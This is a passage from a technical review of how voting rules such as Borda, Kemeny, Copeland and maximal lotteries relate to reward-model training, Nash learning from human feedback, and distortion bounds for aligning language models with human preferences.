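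As τ approaches zero, the soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for each vote that the ranking contradicts and 0 for each vote it agrees with. Its average then becomes the share of votes contradicted, which Kemeny's rule minimises. An and colleagues prove that as τ shrinks, the rewards that minimise the loss converge to a Kemeny ranking, or to the best one the model can produce. The theorem assumes that a minimum exists, which requires some limit on the size of the scores, because without one, lowering τ has the same effect as scaling up every score.

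The results for soft Copeland are weaker. One theorem shows that for a single pair, the best score gap favours the majority's choice. The logistic loss has the same property but still ranks three or more responses by Borda. The theorem about Copeland's rule takes the rewards as fixed, so it doesn't show which rewards minimise the soft Copeland loss. It shows that the average of s over a response's rivals approaches the share of rivals with lower rewards minus the share with higher rewards. This counts wins by the model's scores, not the voters' majorities. For example, under the ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards for Profile 1, B counts as beating A, even though the majority prefers A.

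Minimising the soft Copeland loss does not generally give Copeland's rule. The average of v over all voters is the majority margin of y over z. As s gets steeper, the average loss therefore comes to depend on the total margin of the majorities that a ranking contradicts, and minimising that total is Kemeny's rule. In Profile 2, a steep soft Copeland loss ranks the responses A>B>C, as Kemeny does, instead of tying them. If λ is large instead, the score gaps stay small, and s is almost a straight line near zero, so the loss behaves like squared loss fitted to the margins, which ranks by Borda.

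An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic votes over five, seven or nine alternatives, giving each alternative its own score. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. In a second experiment, each vote came from one of several hidden contexts with different utilities. Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner when there was one, while Bradley–Terry often didn't.

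Bradley–Terry also stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in the populations with transitive utilities. This is surprising, because Borda and Kemeny give the same order if vote shares simply rise with the difference in utility. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from sampling or training rather than the voting rule. These experiments used no language models or human votes.

Unlike majority labels, soft Kemeny doesn't require several annotators per pair, because its average loss depends only on vote shares. In the example with a thousand similar prompts, it could recover A>B>C from single labels. However, its loss is almost flat both when the scores get a pair clearly right and when they get it badly wrong, so training can get stuck on a poor ranking. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach the minimum it describes.

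### How common cycles are

Changing the labels or the loss can't make a single score represent a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. The result doesn't depend on Bradley–Terry or any other formula linking scores to votes.

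If majority preferences form a cycle, some three of the responses in it also form a cycle. Suppose that in a longer cycle, a majority prefers W to X and a majority prefers X to Y. If a majority also prefers Y to W, these three form a cycle. Otherwise, a majority prefers W to Y, and removing X leaves a shorter cycle, to which the same argument applies. A developer with nine responses therefore needs to check only 84 triples to find out whether there is a cycle.

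Their main probability result fixes the number of voters at three or more and lets the number of responses, n, grow. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n),

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. It therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast as responses are added. They prove this for impartial culture, where each voter independently picks a ranking at random with all rankings equally likely, and for the Luce model. In the Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and a voter builds her ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds, and the constants depend on those bounds and on the number of voters.

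The chance of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses. Under impartial culture, three voters produce a cycle among three given responses 1 time in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, and the chance that at least one of them contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. Counting the other triples raises the chance further.

Xiao and colleagues, the same five researchers, say that with three voters the probability of a cycle approaches 1 "polynomially". The paper by Liu and colleagues gives a polynomial rate for a different event, the absence of a Condorcet winner. With three voters, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n. Without ties, having no Condorcet winner implies a cycle, so the polynomial statement is true but weaker than the exponential one.

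Liu and colleagues' own assumptions don't support their broad conclusion that reward models can't accurately capture human preferences. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers y to z is w(y)/(w(y) + w(z)), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores log w, so if the weights differ, the population's majorities contain no cycle and a reward model can represent them exactly. Under impartial culture, the population is evenly split on every pair, so it has no majority preferences for a reward model to misrepresent. The cycles come from drawing a small panel of voters. The theorem shows that such a panel's majorities over many responses will almost certainly contain a cycle, but not that the public's will.

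Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that, for three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide voters among the six rankings produce a cycle. This treats every division as equally likely, so it isn't a measured rate. They cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence from real votes, but they give no rate for elections or preference data. The probability results therefore don't show how often real annotators' majorities form cycles.

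Measuring that rate takes many annotators per pair, because small samples create false cycles. In Profile 1, the majorities form no cycle, but when each pair gets a single label from a different annotator, the labels form one 24% of the time. A developer should count only cycles that persist when the votes are resampled. If a real cycle remains, a policy can randomise over the responses in it.

### What majority labels discard

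Like Copeland's rule, majority labels don't depend on the size of each majority. The table shows the effect for two responses that the base model produces equally often, with λ = 0.1 and β = 1. Each figure is the trained policy's probability of producing the less popular response divided by its probability of producing the more popular one.

| Vote | Fit to vote shares | Fit to majority label |
|---|---|---|
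| 51–49 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 80–20 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 100–0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If two annotators in a hundred change their minds, they can reverse a 51–49 vote. With majority labels, this can turn a response that the policy rarely produces into the one it usually produces, but with vote shares it barely affects the policy.

Majority labels also discard information about how many people lose out. In the college admissions example, vote shares show that 20% of users want to read about the Pell Grant, though not how much they would gain from it. A majority label removes these users' preference from the data, and no later stage of training can recover it.

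Majority labels are easier to defend when annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes. If each annotator independently identifies the better response 70% of the time, a majority of five identifies it 84% of the time. The vote split, which the majority label discards, would then mostly reflect how difficult the comparison was. But if annotators disagree because they want different things, discarding the split loses information about how many of them preferred the other response.

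Xiao and colleagues recognise this problem elsewhere in their paper. If three voters prefer one response and two prefer another, they say, a model that produces only the majority's choice ignores the minority, and a fairer model would produce the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. They call this preference matching and treat it as a minimal requirement whenever one distribution can match all the pairwise shares. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training on vote shares satisfies it if the policy's probabilities are proportional to e^(r(y)). The paper's majority-based loss fails this requirement because it treats the 60–40 vote as unanimous.

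## Choosing a distribution over responses

When majority preferences form a cycle, a majority prefers some other response to whichever one wins. But a language model can vary its answers, so a developer can train it to produce several responses with chosen probabilities. A voting rule called maximal lotteries sets these probabilities from the majority margins. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked out the rule in detail in 1984.

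### A game played with majority margins

Two players each pick a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the majority margin of her response over his, and his payoff is minus that amount. In Profile 2, a player who always picks the same response loses to an opponent who expects it, so it is safer to draw at random. A maximal lottery is a distribution p whose expected payoff is never negative, whatever the opponent picks:

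Σ p(y)·m(y, z) ≥ 0 for every response z,

where the sum runs over all responses y, and m(y, z) is the margin of y over z. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a distribution exists, and a linear program finds it.

If the lottery plays against itself, its average payoff is zero. The payoff against each response is at least zero, so it must be exactly zero against every response that the lottery uses. For Profile 2, this gives three equations:

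- Against A: 0.20·p(C) − 0.30·p(B) = 0
- Against B: 0.30·p(A) − 0.50·p(C) = 0
- Against C: 0.50·p(B) − 0.20·p(A) = 0

The first makes p(C) 1.5 times p(B), and the third makes p(A) 2.5 times p(B). Since the probabilities sum to 1, A gets 0.5, B gets 0.2 and C gets 0.3. The payoffs are then 0.06 − 0.06, 0.15 − 0.15 and 0.10 − 0.10, all zero as required. In any three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

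In Profile 1, A beats both B and C by 0.20. Putting any probability on B or C would give a negative payoff against A, so A gets all the probability.

In the earlier thirteen-voter example, where the Condorcet methods disagreed, A gets probability 5/9, B gets 3/9 and D gets 1/9. C gets zero because every voter prefers B to C. Removing C leaves the other probabilities unchanged, whereas adding C changed the winner under ranked pairs and Kemeny.

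Kreweras's version uses only the direction of each majority, so it gives each response in Profile 2 a probability of one third. Fishburn's version, the one discussed here, also uses the size of each majority. There is exactly one maximal lottery if the number of voters is odd and no ballot contains a tie. There can be several if the number is even. For example, when the voters split evenly between A and B, any mixture of the two is maximal.

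### Clones and merged electorates

Maximal lotteries elect a Condorcet winner with certainty and give zero probability to any response that everyone ranks below another. They are also independent of exact clones. If every voter in Profile 2 ranks a copy C′ directly below C, the copy gets zero probability and the other probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the same copy changed the winners under Copeland and Kemeny.

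Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that two axioms single out this rule:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters both accept a lottery, the merged group accepts it too.
- Composition-consistency: replacing a response with a set of clones leaves the other probabilities alone, and the clones divide the original's probability as they would if they were the only candidates.

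Population-consistency follows from the definition because margins, counted in voters, add up when groups merge. A lottery with no negative payoff in either group therefore has none in the merged group. To illustrate composition-consistency, suppose we replace C in Profile 2 with three variants whose margins against each other repeat Profile 2's cycle. The variants split C's probability of 0.3 in the same proportions as the original lottery, so they get 0.15, 0.06 and 0.09.

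The theorem also assumes background conditions, such as continuity and a limit on how often the rule returns more than one lottery. Under those conditions, no rule that only declares winners or ties can satisfy both axioms. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the results from shares of an electorate to finite numbers of voters. Its proof requires an unlimited number of possible candidates. With a limited number, other rules can satisfy both axioms, but the lotteries they return are still approximately maximal. The difference probably matters little for a language model because it has so many possible responses.

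Composition-consistency is the more debatable axiom, because together with population-consistency it implies majority rule between two responses. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and returns her first choice, satisfies population-consistency, and adding clones of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. It violates only the part of composition-consistency that governs how clones divide their share. In Profile 1 it gives A 60% and B 40%, so anyone who thinks a 60–40 split of opinion should produce a 60–40 split of answers has to reject composition-consistency.

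### How chance avoids the older conflicts

Lotteries avoid the conflict between Condorcet consistency and reinforcement in the earlier example with nine voters. The first group's majorities form a symmetric cycle, so its only acceptable outcome is a lottery that gives each candidate a one-third chance. The second group's only acceptable outcome is A with certainty. Because the groups have no acceptable outcome in common, reinforcement doesn't restrict the merged group's outcome, and C, its Condorcet winner, can win.

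Strict reinforcement also requires that merging two groups add no new winners. Brandl and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries can fail this requirement when the groups have opposite preferences that cancel out, because every lottery is then maximal. The requirement holds when the merged group has only one maximal lottery.

A similar argument weakens the no-show paradox. Let p be the lottery without a particular voter and q the lottery with her. Before she votes, q can't beat p on average, and after she votes, p can't beat q. Her ballot is the only change, so she must prefer a draw from q to a draw from p at least as often as the reverse. Her average utility can still fall if the rarer cases in which she prefers the draw from p matter much more to her.

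Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries get around Arrow's theorem, and Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, list independence of irrelevant alternatives among the rule's properties. Both papers rely on a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt about collective preferences between whole lotteries. As Maura-Rivero and colleagues state them, the theorem's conditions don't require the collective preference to be transitive. In Profile 2 that preference still places A over B, B over C and C over A, so the rule gets around Arrow's theorem by giving up Social Ordering. Independence in the everyday sense fails too. If we remove C from Profile 2, A's probability rises from 50% to 100% and B's falls from 20% to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Only removing a response that had zero probability leaves the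 other probabilities unchanged.

### What the lottery gets wrong

A response's probability can rise when some voters rank it lower. Suppose 5% of the voters in Profile 2 switch from A>B>C to A>C>B. B's margin over C falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the other margins stay the same. The new probabilities are 44% for A, 22% for B and 33% for C, a gain of two percentage points for B. B's smaller margin over C makes C a better choice. This hurts A, which is the response that beats B.

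The probabilities also aren't proportional to voters' support. In Profile 2, 35% of voters rank B first and 25% rank C first, but the lottery gives B 20% and C 30%. When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery gives every other response zero probability, even if the vote was 51–49.

Independence of exact clones doesn't extend to near-copies either. Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate clone can change the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 51% of voters prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. Then a rewording of B is added that appeals to a few more voters, and 51% prefer it to both A and B. All the probability moves from A to the reworded B. The problem arises near ties, where a few votes can change the winner under majority rule itself. If the original lottery is unique, the other responses' probabilities return to their earlier values as the copy approaches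 the original, but how close it must be depends on how close the votes are to a tie.

### Whether users should get random answers

Pásztor and colleagues object that randomness is undesirable where users need consistent and reliable answers. Two people who ask the same medical question could get conflicting advice because of a random draw. Also, whichever response is drawn in Profile 2, there is another response that at least 60% of voters prefer to it.

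That last complaint applies equally to any fixed answer in a cycle. Maximal lotteries also tend to randomize among only a few candidates. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 candidates in which, on average, fewer than four had any chance of being chosen. They think people accept lotteries more readily for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, than for a presidential election. Most chatbot answers are closer to the lunch decision. Developers already sample responses at random, so using a maximal lottery would just change the probabilities. For questions of fact or safety, though, a cycle among annotators is a reason to check the answer rather than draw lots.

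### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program can't list every response a language model might write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead plays the same game between policies. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the first. Because the preference model scores pairs, it can represent cyclic preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to slightly earlier work by Wang and colleagues.

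The win rate P(π≻π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π′. The aim is a policy whose win rate against its worst opponent is as high as possible:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π≻π′).

A win rate equals (1 + expected margin)/2, so for a single prompt the solution is the maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and extend it to annotators who are sometimes indifferent. The result holds if indifferent annotators choose at random. If they tend to pick whichever response appears first, that would distort the result, so the order of presentation should be random.

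As in standard RLHF, training adds a penalty for leaving the base model. The payoff becomes

P(π≻π′) − τ·KL(π ‖ π_base) + τ·KL(π′ ‖ π_base),

where τ plays the part that 1/β plays in standard training. The training loop repeats four steps:

1. Sample a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from an opponent policy.
2. Ask the preference model how likely an annotator is to prefer the current policy's response.
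3. Adjust the policy to make responses with high win rates more common, allowing for the penalty.
4. Update the opponent. In the version called Nash-MD, it is a mixture of the current policy and the base model.

The result depends on the preference model, which has to estimate vote shares for pairs that nobody compared. The policy may find responses that exploit the model's mistakes. Pásztor and colleagues list the need for an accurate and representative preference function as a main limitation of both Nash learning and their own method. Munos and colleagues point out that live annotators could replace the model. One person's answer, recorded as 1 or 0, equals the vote share on average, so the updates avoid the bias of an approximate model. But people would have to be available throughout training.

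### What the penalty changes

With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often without always choosing the best. It satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(P(y≻π)/τ),

where P(y≻π) is the win rate of y against the policy's own output. This is the usual policy formula with a win rate in place of the reward.

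The penalty can undo Condorcet consistency. The table shows the equilibrium for Profile 1 when the base model produces the three responses equally often.

| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When τ is large, the penalty keeps the policy close to the base model, so P(y≻π) is close to y's Borda score against the base model's output. This restores the Borda order. B stays ahead of A until C's share of the policy's output drops below the one-fifth threshold, which happens only when τ is under about 0.43.

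With a light penalty, the equilibrium comes close to the maximal lottery. Once A dominates the policy's output, A's win rate is about 0.1 higher than B's, which multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.1/τ). This factor is 2.7 at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.01. Halpern and colleagues report that a welfare guarantee for Nash learning holds under any penalty, if we compare the policy only with others that stay as close to the base model. The guarantee concerns average utility and doesn't restore the majority axioms.

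### Self-play

Both players in the game have the same options and opposite payoffs, so one policy can play both sides. Swamy and colleagues introduced such a method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), in 2024. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' implementation, the policy writes k responses to a prompt, and each response's reward is its average win share against the other k − 1. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy, and the process repeats.

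The reward is in effect a Borda score computed against the policy's own current responses. In Profile 1, B may earn the highest reward at first because it often beats C, but A overtakes it as the policy produces less of C. When preferences form a cycle, as in Profile 2, no response keeps the highest reward. If the policy mostly produces A, then C earns the most. Once C is common, B does, and after that A does again. The policy can keep cycling through the three responses, and only its average over all rounds approaches the maximal lottery.

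SPO therefore returns a uniform mixture of the policies from every round. To use that mixture exactly, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each answer. Pásztor and colleagues list about ten later methods for finding the equilibrium, some of which guarantee that the final policy converges without being mixed with earlier ones. Comparing responses also takes more computation than scoring them, since eight responses need eight calls to a reward model but up to 28 to a preference model.

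### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues argue that simultaneous play can hinder convergence because each player's opponent keeps changing during training. In their method, Stackelberg learning from human feedback, the players take turns. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it and writes one that annotators should prefer. The Leader is trained to write responses that compare well with the Follower's reply. One network can play both parts, using a prompt to improve the previous answer when it acts as the Follower. The Follower learns faster than the Leader, which makes the Leader's training objective more stable. As with SPO, the convergence guarantee covers only the average over training.

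Without penalties, the Leader has no reason to randomise. In Profile 2 it picks A, whose worst result is a 60–40 loss to C. The Follower answers A with C, B with A and C with B.

Choosing the response with the smallest worst defeat is the minimax rule, so the Leader has the same faults as minimax. In the earlier example where minimax elects D, a Condorcet loser, an unpenalised Leader would also choose D. The maximal lottery gives D zero probability and divides the probability among A, B and C as before. The Leader avoids random answers this way, but it loses independence of clones.

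The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. Suppose the three groups in Profile 2 were equal in size and the user belonged to the group that ranks A first. Independent draws from the maximal lottery would produce A within two answers 56% of the time and within three answers 70% of the time. With a Leader that starts at random, the figures are 67% and 100%, because the Follower moves around the cycle without repeating an answer. This works because the user rejects the answers she doesn't like, which removes part of the aggregation problem.

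### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested standard RLHF against SPO on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They prompted the model to name its favourite colour from a list of two or three. For each of three simulated populations, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing a pair of colours and a voter at random. For standard RLHF, they fitted a reward model to these data and trained a policy on it. For SPO, they trained another copy of Gemma on the win shares.

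| Population | Standard RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue>red>green, 40% red>green>blue | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 60% blue>red, 40% red>blue | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One colour, always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first population is Profile 1, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. Adding green to the list reversed the result of standard RLHF, as the Borda theorem predicts, but did not change SPO's. In the cycle, the three rewards should be equal. In the reported run, random variation in the sample and in training gave green a slight lead, and the policy then produced only green.

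These results confirm that the theory describes trained networks, but only in a very simple case. SPO looked up the vote shares in a table, so it had no preference model that could be wrong. Neither method used a penalty for leaving the base model. Such a penalty would have kept standard RLHF from settling entirely on one colour in the cycle. The researchers also forced 10% of SPO's training samples to be uniform draws from the three colours and rewarded varied output. Uniform draws would be impossible for open-ended answers, because there is no short list to draw from.

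### Comparisons on open-ended answers

The early tests on real text used summaries. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Munos and colleagues found that preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and that Nash-MD produced better summaries than an RLHF baseline. A related method, Online IPO, also beat RLHF in a 2024 study by Calandriello and colleagues. The language model PaLM 2 judged the summaries in both studies.

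Pásztor and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on HelpSteer2. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, for 1,000 steps with each of three methods: RLOO (a form of standard RLHF), Nash-MD, and their own Stackelberg method. Each figure is the average preference score for the row model over the column model.

| | Original model | RLOO | Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 59% | – | 39% |
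| Nash-MD | 72% | 61% | – |
| Stackelberg Leader | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| Stackelberg Follower | 80% | 66% | 59% |

Nash-MD and the Leader clearly beat RLOO and tied with each other. But the test favours these two game-based methods, because the judge was the same preference model, fitted to HelpSteer2, that they train against. The best setting of τ was 0.001, which is light enough regularisation for the policies to exploit the judge's errors as well as its correct judgements.

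The Follower's lead requires a second generation per answer, but asking a model to try again doesn't by itself produce the same gain. When each model revised its own first answers, the judge preferred the revision 61% of the time for the Stackelberg model, 49% for Nash-MD and 40% for RLOO.

A larger test used an 8-billion-parameter model and outside benchmarks but did not include a Nash method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges answers, the Follower won 45% of comparisons after a correction for length, the Leader 35%, and a DPO model trained from the same starting point 33%. Without the correction, DPO won 40%, the Follower 34% and the Leader 26%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, DPO scored 75%, the Leader 72% and the Follower 62%, which was lower than the model's 67% before training.

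None of the comparisons on open-ended text isolates the effect of the voting rule. The game-based methods differ from their rivals in target, feedback model and training algorithm, and any of these could explain a higher win rate. A direct test would use prompts where many annotators' preferences show a stable majority winner that differs from the Borda winner, and would measure how often each policy produces the majority winner. Only the colour experiments come close to this design, and they used simulated voters.

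## Estimating lost welfare and the minority's share

A voting rule can satisfy many axioms and still choose a response that leaves people badly off or gives a large minority nothing it wants. A developer has to estimate the size of each problem separately, and pairwise comparisons provide only part of the information needed.

### Identical votes, different welfare

The table gives two sets of utilities that both produce Profile 1, if each voter always picks the response worth more to her.

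| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, the 60% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1, the 40% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Case 1, average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Case 2, the 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2, the 40% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Case 2, average | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Every Condorcet method elects A in both cases, which is wrong in Case 1. Borda elects B in both, which is wrong in Case 2. No other rule that uses only rankings can get both right, because the rankings are the same in both cases.

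Rescaling each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem. A then averages 0.60 and B averages 0.4 + 0.6v, where v is what B is worth to the 60%. B is better if v is above one third, but v can't be determined from the votes. Rescaling also hides that the 40% in Case 2 care very little which response they get.

### Distortion

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a rule achieves. Choosing A in Case 1 gives a ratio of 1.6, and choosing B in Case 2 gives 3.6. When voters always pick the response they value more, Borda and all Condorcet-consistent rules have infinite distortion, and even the best lottery's distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

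Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get much better bounds by assuming that people choose noisily. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1, and prefers y to z with probability

σ(η·(u(y) − u(z))).

The parameter η (β in their paper) sets how reliably users pick the response they value more. If a user picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, η is about 4.6.

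The noise makes it possible to tell how strong preferences are, because people with a slight preference choose almost at random. At η = 4.6, A gets 37% of the votes against B in Case 1, where the 60% barely prefer A, and 70% in Case 2. Borda and the Condorcet methods would therefore pick the better response in both cases.

The votes still understate strong preferences, because the logistic curve flattens out. A utility gap of 0.1 moves a user's choice probability 11 points away from an even split, and a gap of 1 moves it 49 points. The larger gap is ten times the size but has only about four times the effect. The greatest possible understatement of this kind is

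D(η) = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

With unlimited users and no limit on how far the policy may move, Gölz and colleagues prove three bounds:

- If each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D(η) when there are many responses.
- Nash learning, which here means maximal lotteries, has a distortion of exactly D(η).
- Borda, and so standard reward training, has a distortion of at most D(η)². With three or more responses it is always worse than D(η), and for large η it is at least about η.

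| Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

At 99%, Nash learning therefore guarantees at least 43% of the best possible average utility, while the guarantee for Borda is 18%.

An example shows why no rule can do better than about D(η). Suppose 18.7% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. At η = 4.6, the vote splits evenly on every pair of responses. The minority's favorite has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081, but the votes don't distinguish it from them. With many responses, a rule would select it only by luck, and would otherwise select one with an average utility 2.3 times lower. Making the majority's preference weaker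 and the minority smaller brings this factor up to D(η).

If each user answers several questions, a rule could use patterns within her answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser no more probability than a uniform draw would. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet this condition.

### Why Borda can lose more

The proof for Nash learning takes one step. Let U(π) be the average utility of the Nash policy and U(π*) that of the best policy. The logistic curve lies between straight lines, which gives

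(win rate of π over π*) − ½ ≤ η·(U(π)/4 − ℓ·U(π*)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

The Nash policy wins at least half the votes against every other policy, including the best one, so the left-hand side can't be negative. Therefore U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(η).

The Borda winner may lose to the best response head to head. We know only that it does at least as well as that response on average against the sampled opponents, so we have to compare their utilities in two steps, first the winner with those opponents and then the opponents with the best response. The votes can understate strong preferences in each step, so the factor D(η) enters twice.

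### Staying near the base model

In practice, training also keeps the policy close to the base model, and the bound for Borda fails under this constraint. One example has three responses, X, Y and Z, with η = 4.6.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 95% of users | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Value to 5% of users | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Votes against X | – | 4.8% | 5.9% |

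Suppose X makes up 96% of the responses in the comparison data, and Y and Z make up 2% each. Y and Z are then compared with X nearly every time, and Z gets a higher reward than Y because it does slightly better against X. This would do no harm if the policy could switch to X, which has the highest reward. But suppose the base model writes Y and Z half the time each, and X so rarely that no permitted change can make it common. Standard training then moves the policy to Z, even though Z is worth about a quarter as much as Y and 68% of votes favour Y when the two are compared directly. Nash learning uses that direct comparison and moves the policy to Y.

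Gölz and colleagues prove that in examples of this kind the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently from the same distribution, no function of η bounds their distortion. Nash learning keeps its bound of D(η) in all these settings, provided every pair has some chance of being compared. This bound is relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the base model.

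The same analysis covers leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where a user's utility is how useful a model's answer is for her task. The top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are also concerned that Chatbot Arena compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### What the worst case leaves open

These bounds compare guarantees, so they don't show that Nash learning gives higher average utility on ordinary data. In the exponential examples, the comparison data consist mostly of a response that the base model hardly ever writes, but developers often sample comparisons from the base model itself. For that case, Gölz and colleagues know that distortion can reach about η but leave the upper bound open.

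Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, re-examine the exponential result for RLHF with reward clipping, which caps the learned rewards. The paper focuses on the mismatch between the training data and the base model's outputs, and its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The large gap between the two methods may therefore depend on conditions that a developer can avoid.

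The noise model is also open to question. Someone who slightly but reliably prefers bullet points will choose them every time, and the model represents that consistency as a strong preference. It also assumes that every user has the same η and that everyone's utilities fit on one scale from 0 to 1. The theorems cover only a single prompt, so they don't account for errors that arise when a reward model generalises to new prompts.

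### Asking each person more than one question

A developer may care about how utility is distributed as well as its average. Suppose one response is worth 2 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who values equality would choose the first. So would one who maximises Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's utilities. With two users, that product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second.

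One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to choose an aggregation rule. The vote splits evenly whether everyone is indifferent between two responses or half the users strongly prefer one and half the other. Asking each person again would distinguish these cases, because indifferent people would repeat their first answer about half the time, while people with strong preferences would almost always repeat it.

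The second question can also be about a different pair. In the two earlier profiles, every cell of the pairwise matrix is 0.5, but B is the first choice of nobody in the first and of half the voters in the second. If each voter compares B with A and then with C, nobody in the first profile prefers B both times, while half the voters in the second do. Asking each voter for the best of the three would show the same difference with one question.

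Halpern and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that this holds more generally. Chidambaram and colleagues and Ge and colleagues studied voters whose utilities are linear in known features. Even with this structure, one comparison per person doesn't reveal which of two responses a more egalitarian objective should prefer. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of voter types, which lets a developer optimise any welfare function. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that best-of-three choices give essentially complete identification in another model, again under conditions on its structure.

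A developer gets these benefits only by keeping each person's answers linked and analyzing them together. Standard reward training discards the links by adding all the comparisons into one loss.

### What response times may add

People tend to decide faster when they care more, so the time an annotator takes could show how strong her preference is. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence for one response or the other accumulates as a random walk. The walk has drift v, the difference in utility between the responses, and the annotator decides when it reaches b or −b. She chooses the response she values more with probability σ(2b|v|), so her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula if we ignore response times.

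In the earlier college admissions example, mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. If the users who gain choose correctly 99% of the time, the model predicts that, on average, they will decide in less than half the time the others take, so their faster answers can be given more weight.

Echenique and colleagues record each choice as +1 or −1 and derive a weight for each response time, such that the average of weight × choice equals the average utility difference. The weight depends on b, which they estimate from the response times themselves. The method needs only one comparison from each anonymous annotator. On simulated data and on an existing dataset of choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, it did as well as a version that was given b. An estimate from choices alone had a bias that more data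 didn't remove.

These tests did not involve language-model responses, and standard alignment datasets don't record response times. The main result assumes that all annotators share the same b, so someone who is naturally quick looks like someone who cares a lot. Reading time is likely to be a larger problem, since an annotator may spend minutes reading two long answers and seconds deciding between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but a developer would need to test them on real annotation work before using them.

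### Giving each group its share

High average utility doesn't guarantee that a minority gets anything. Without a penalty for diverging from the base model, Borda and maximal lotteries both give the losing side of a 51–49 vote nothing.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a rule that gives each group something. A group consists of the voters who rank the same response first. Besides monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, the rule satisfies two new axioms:

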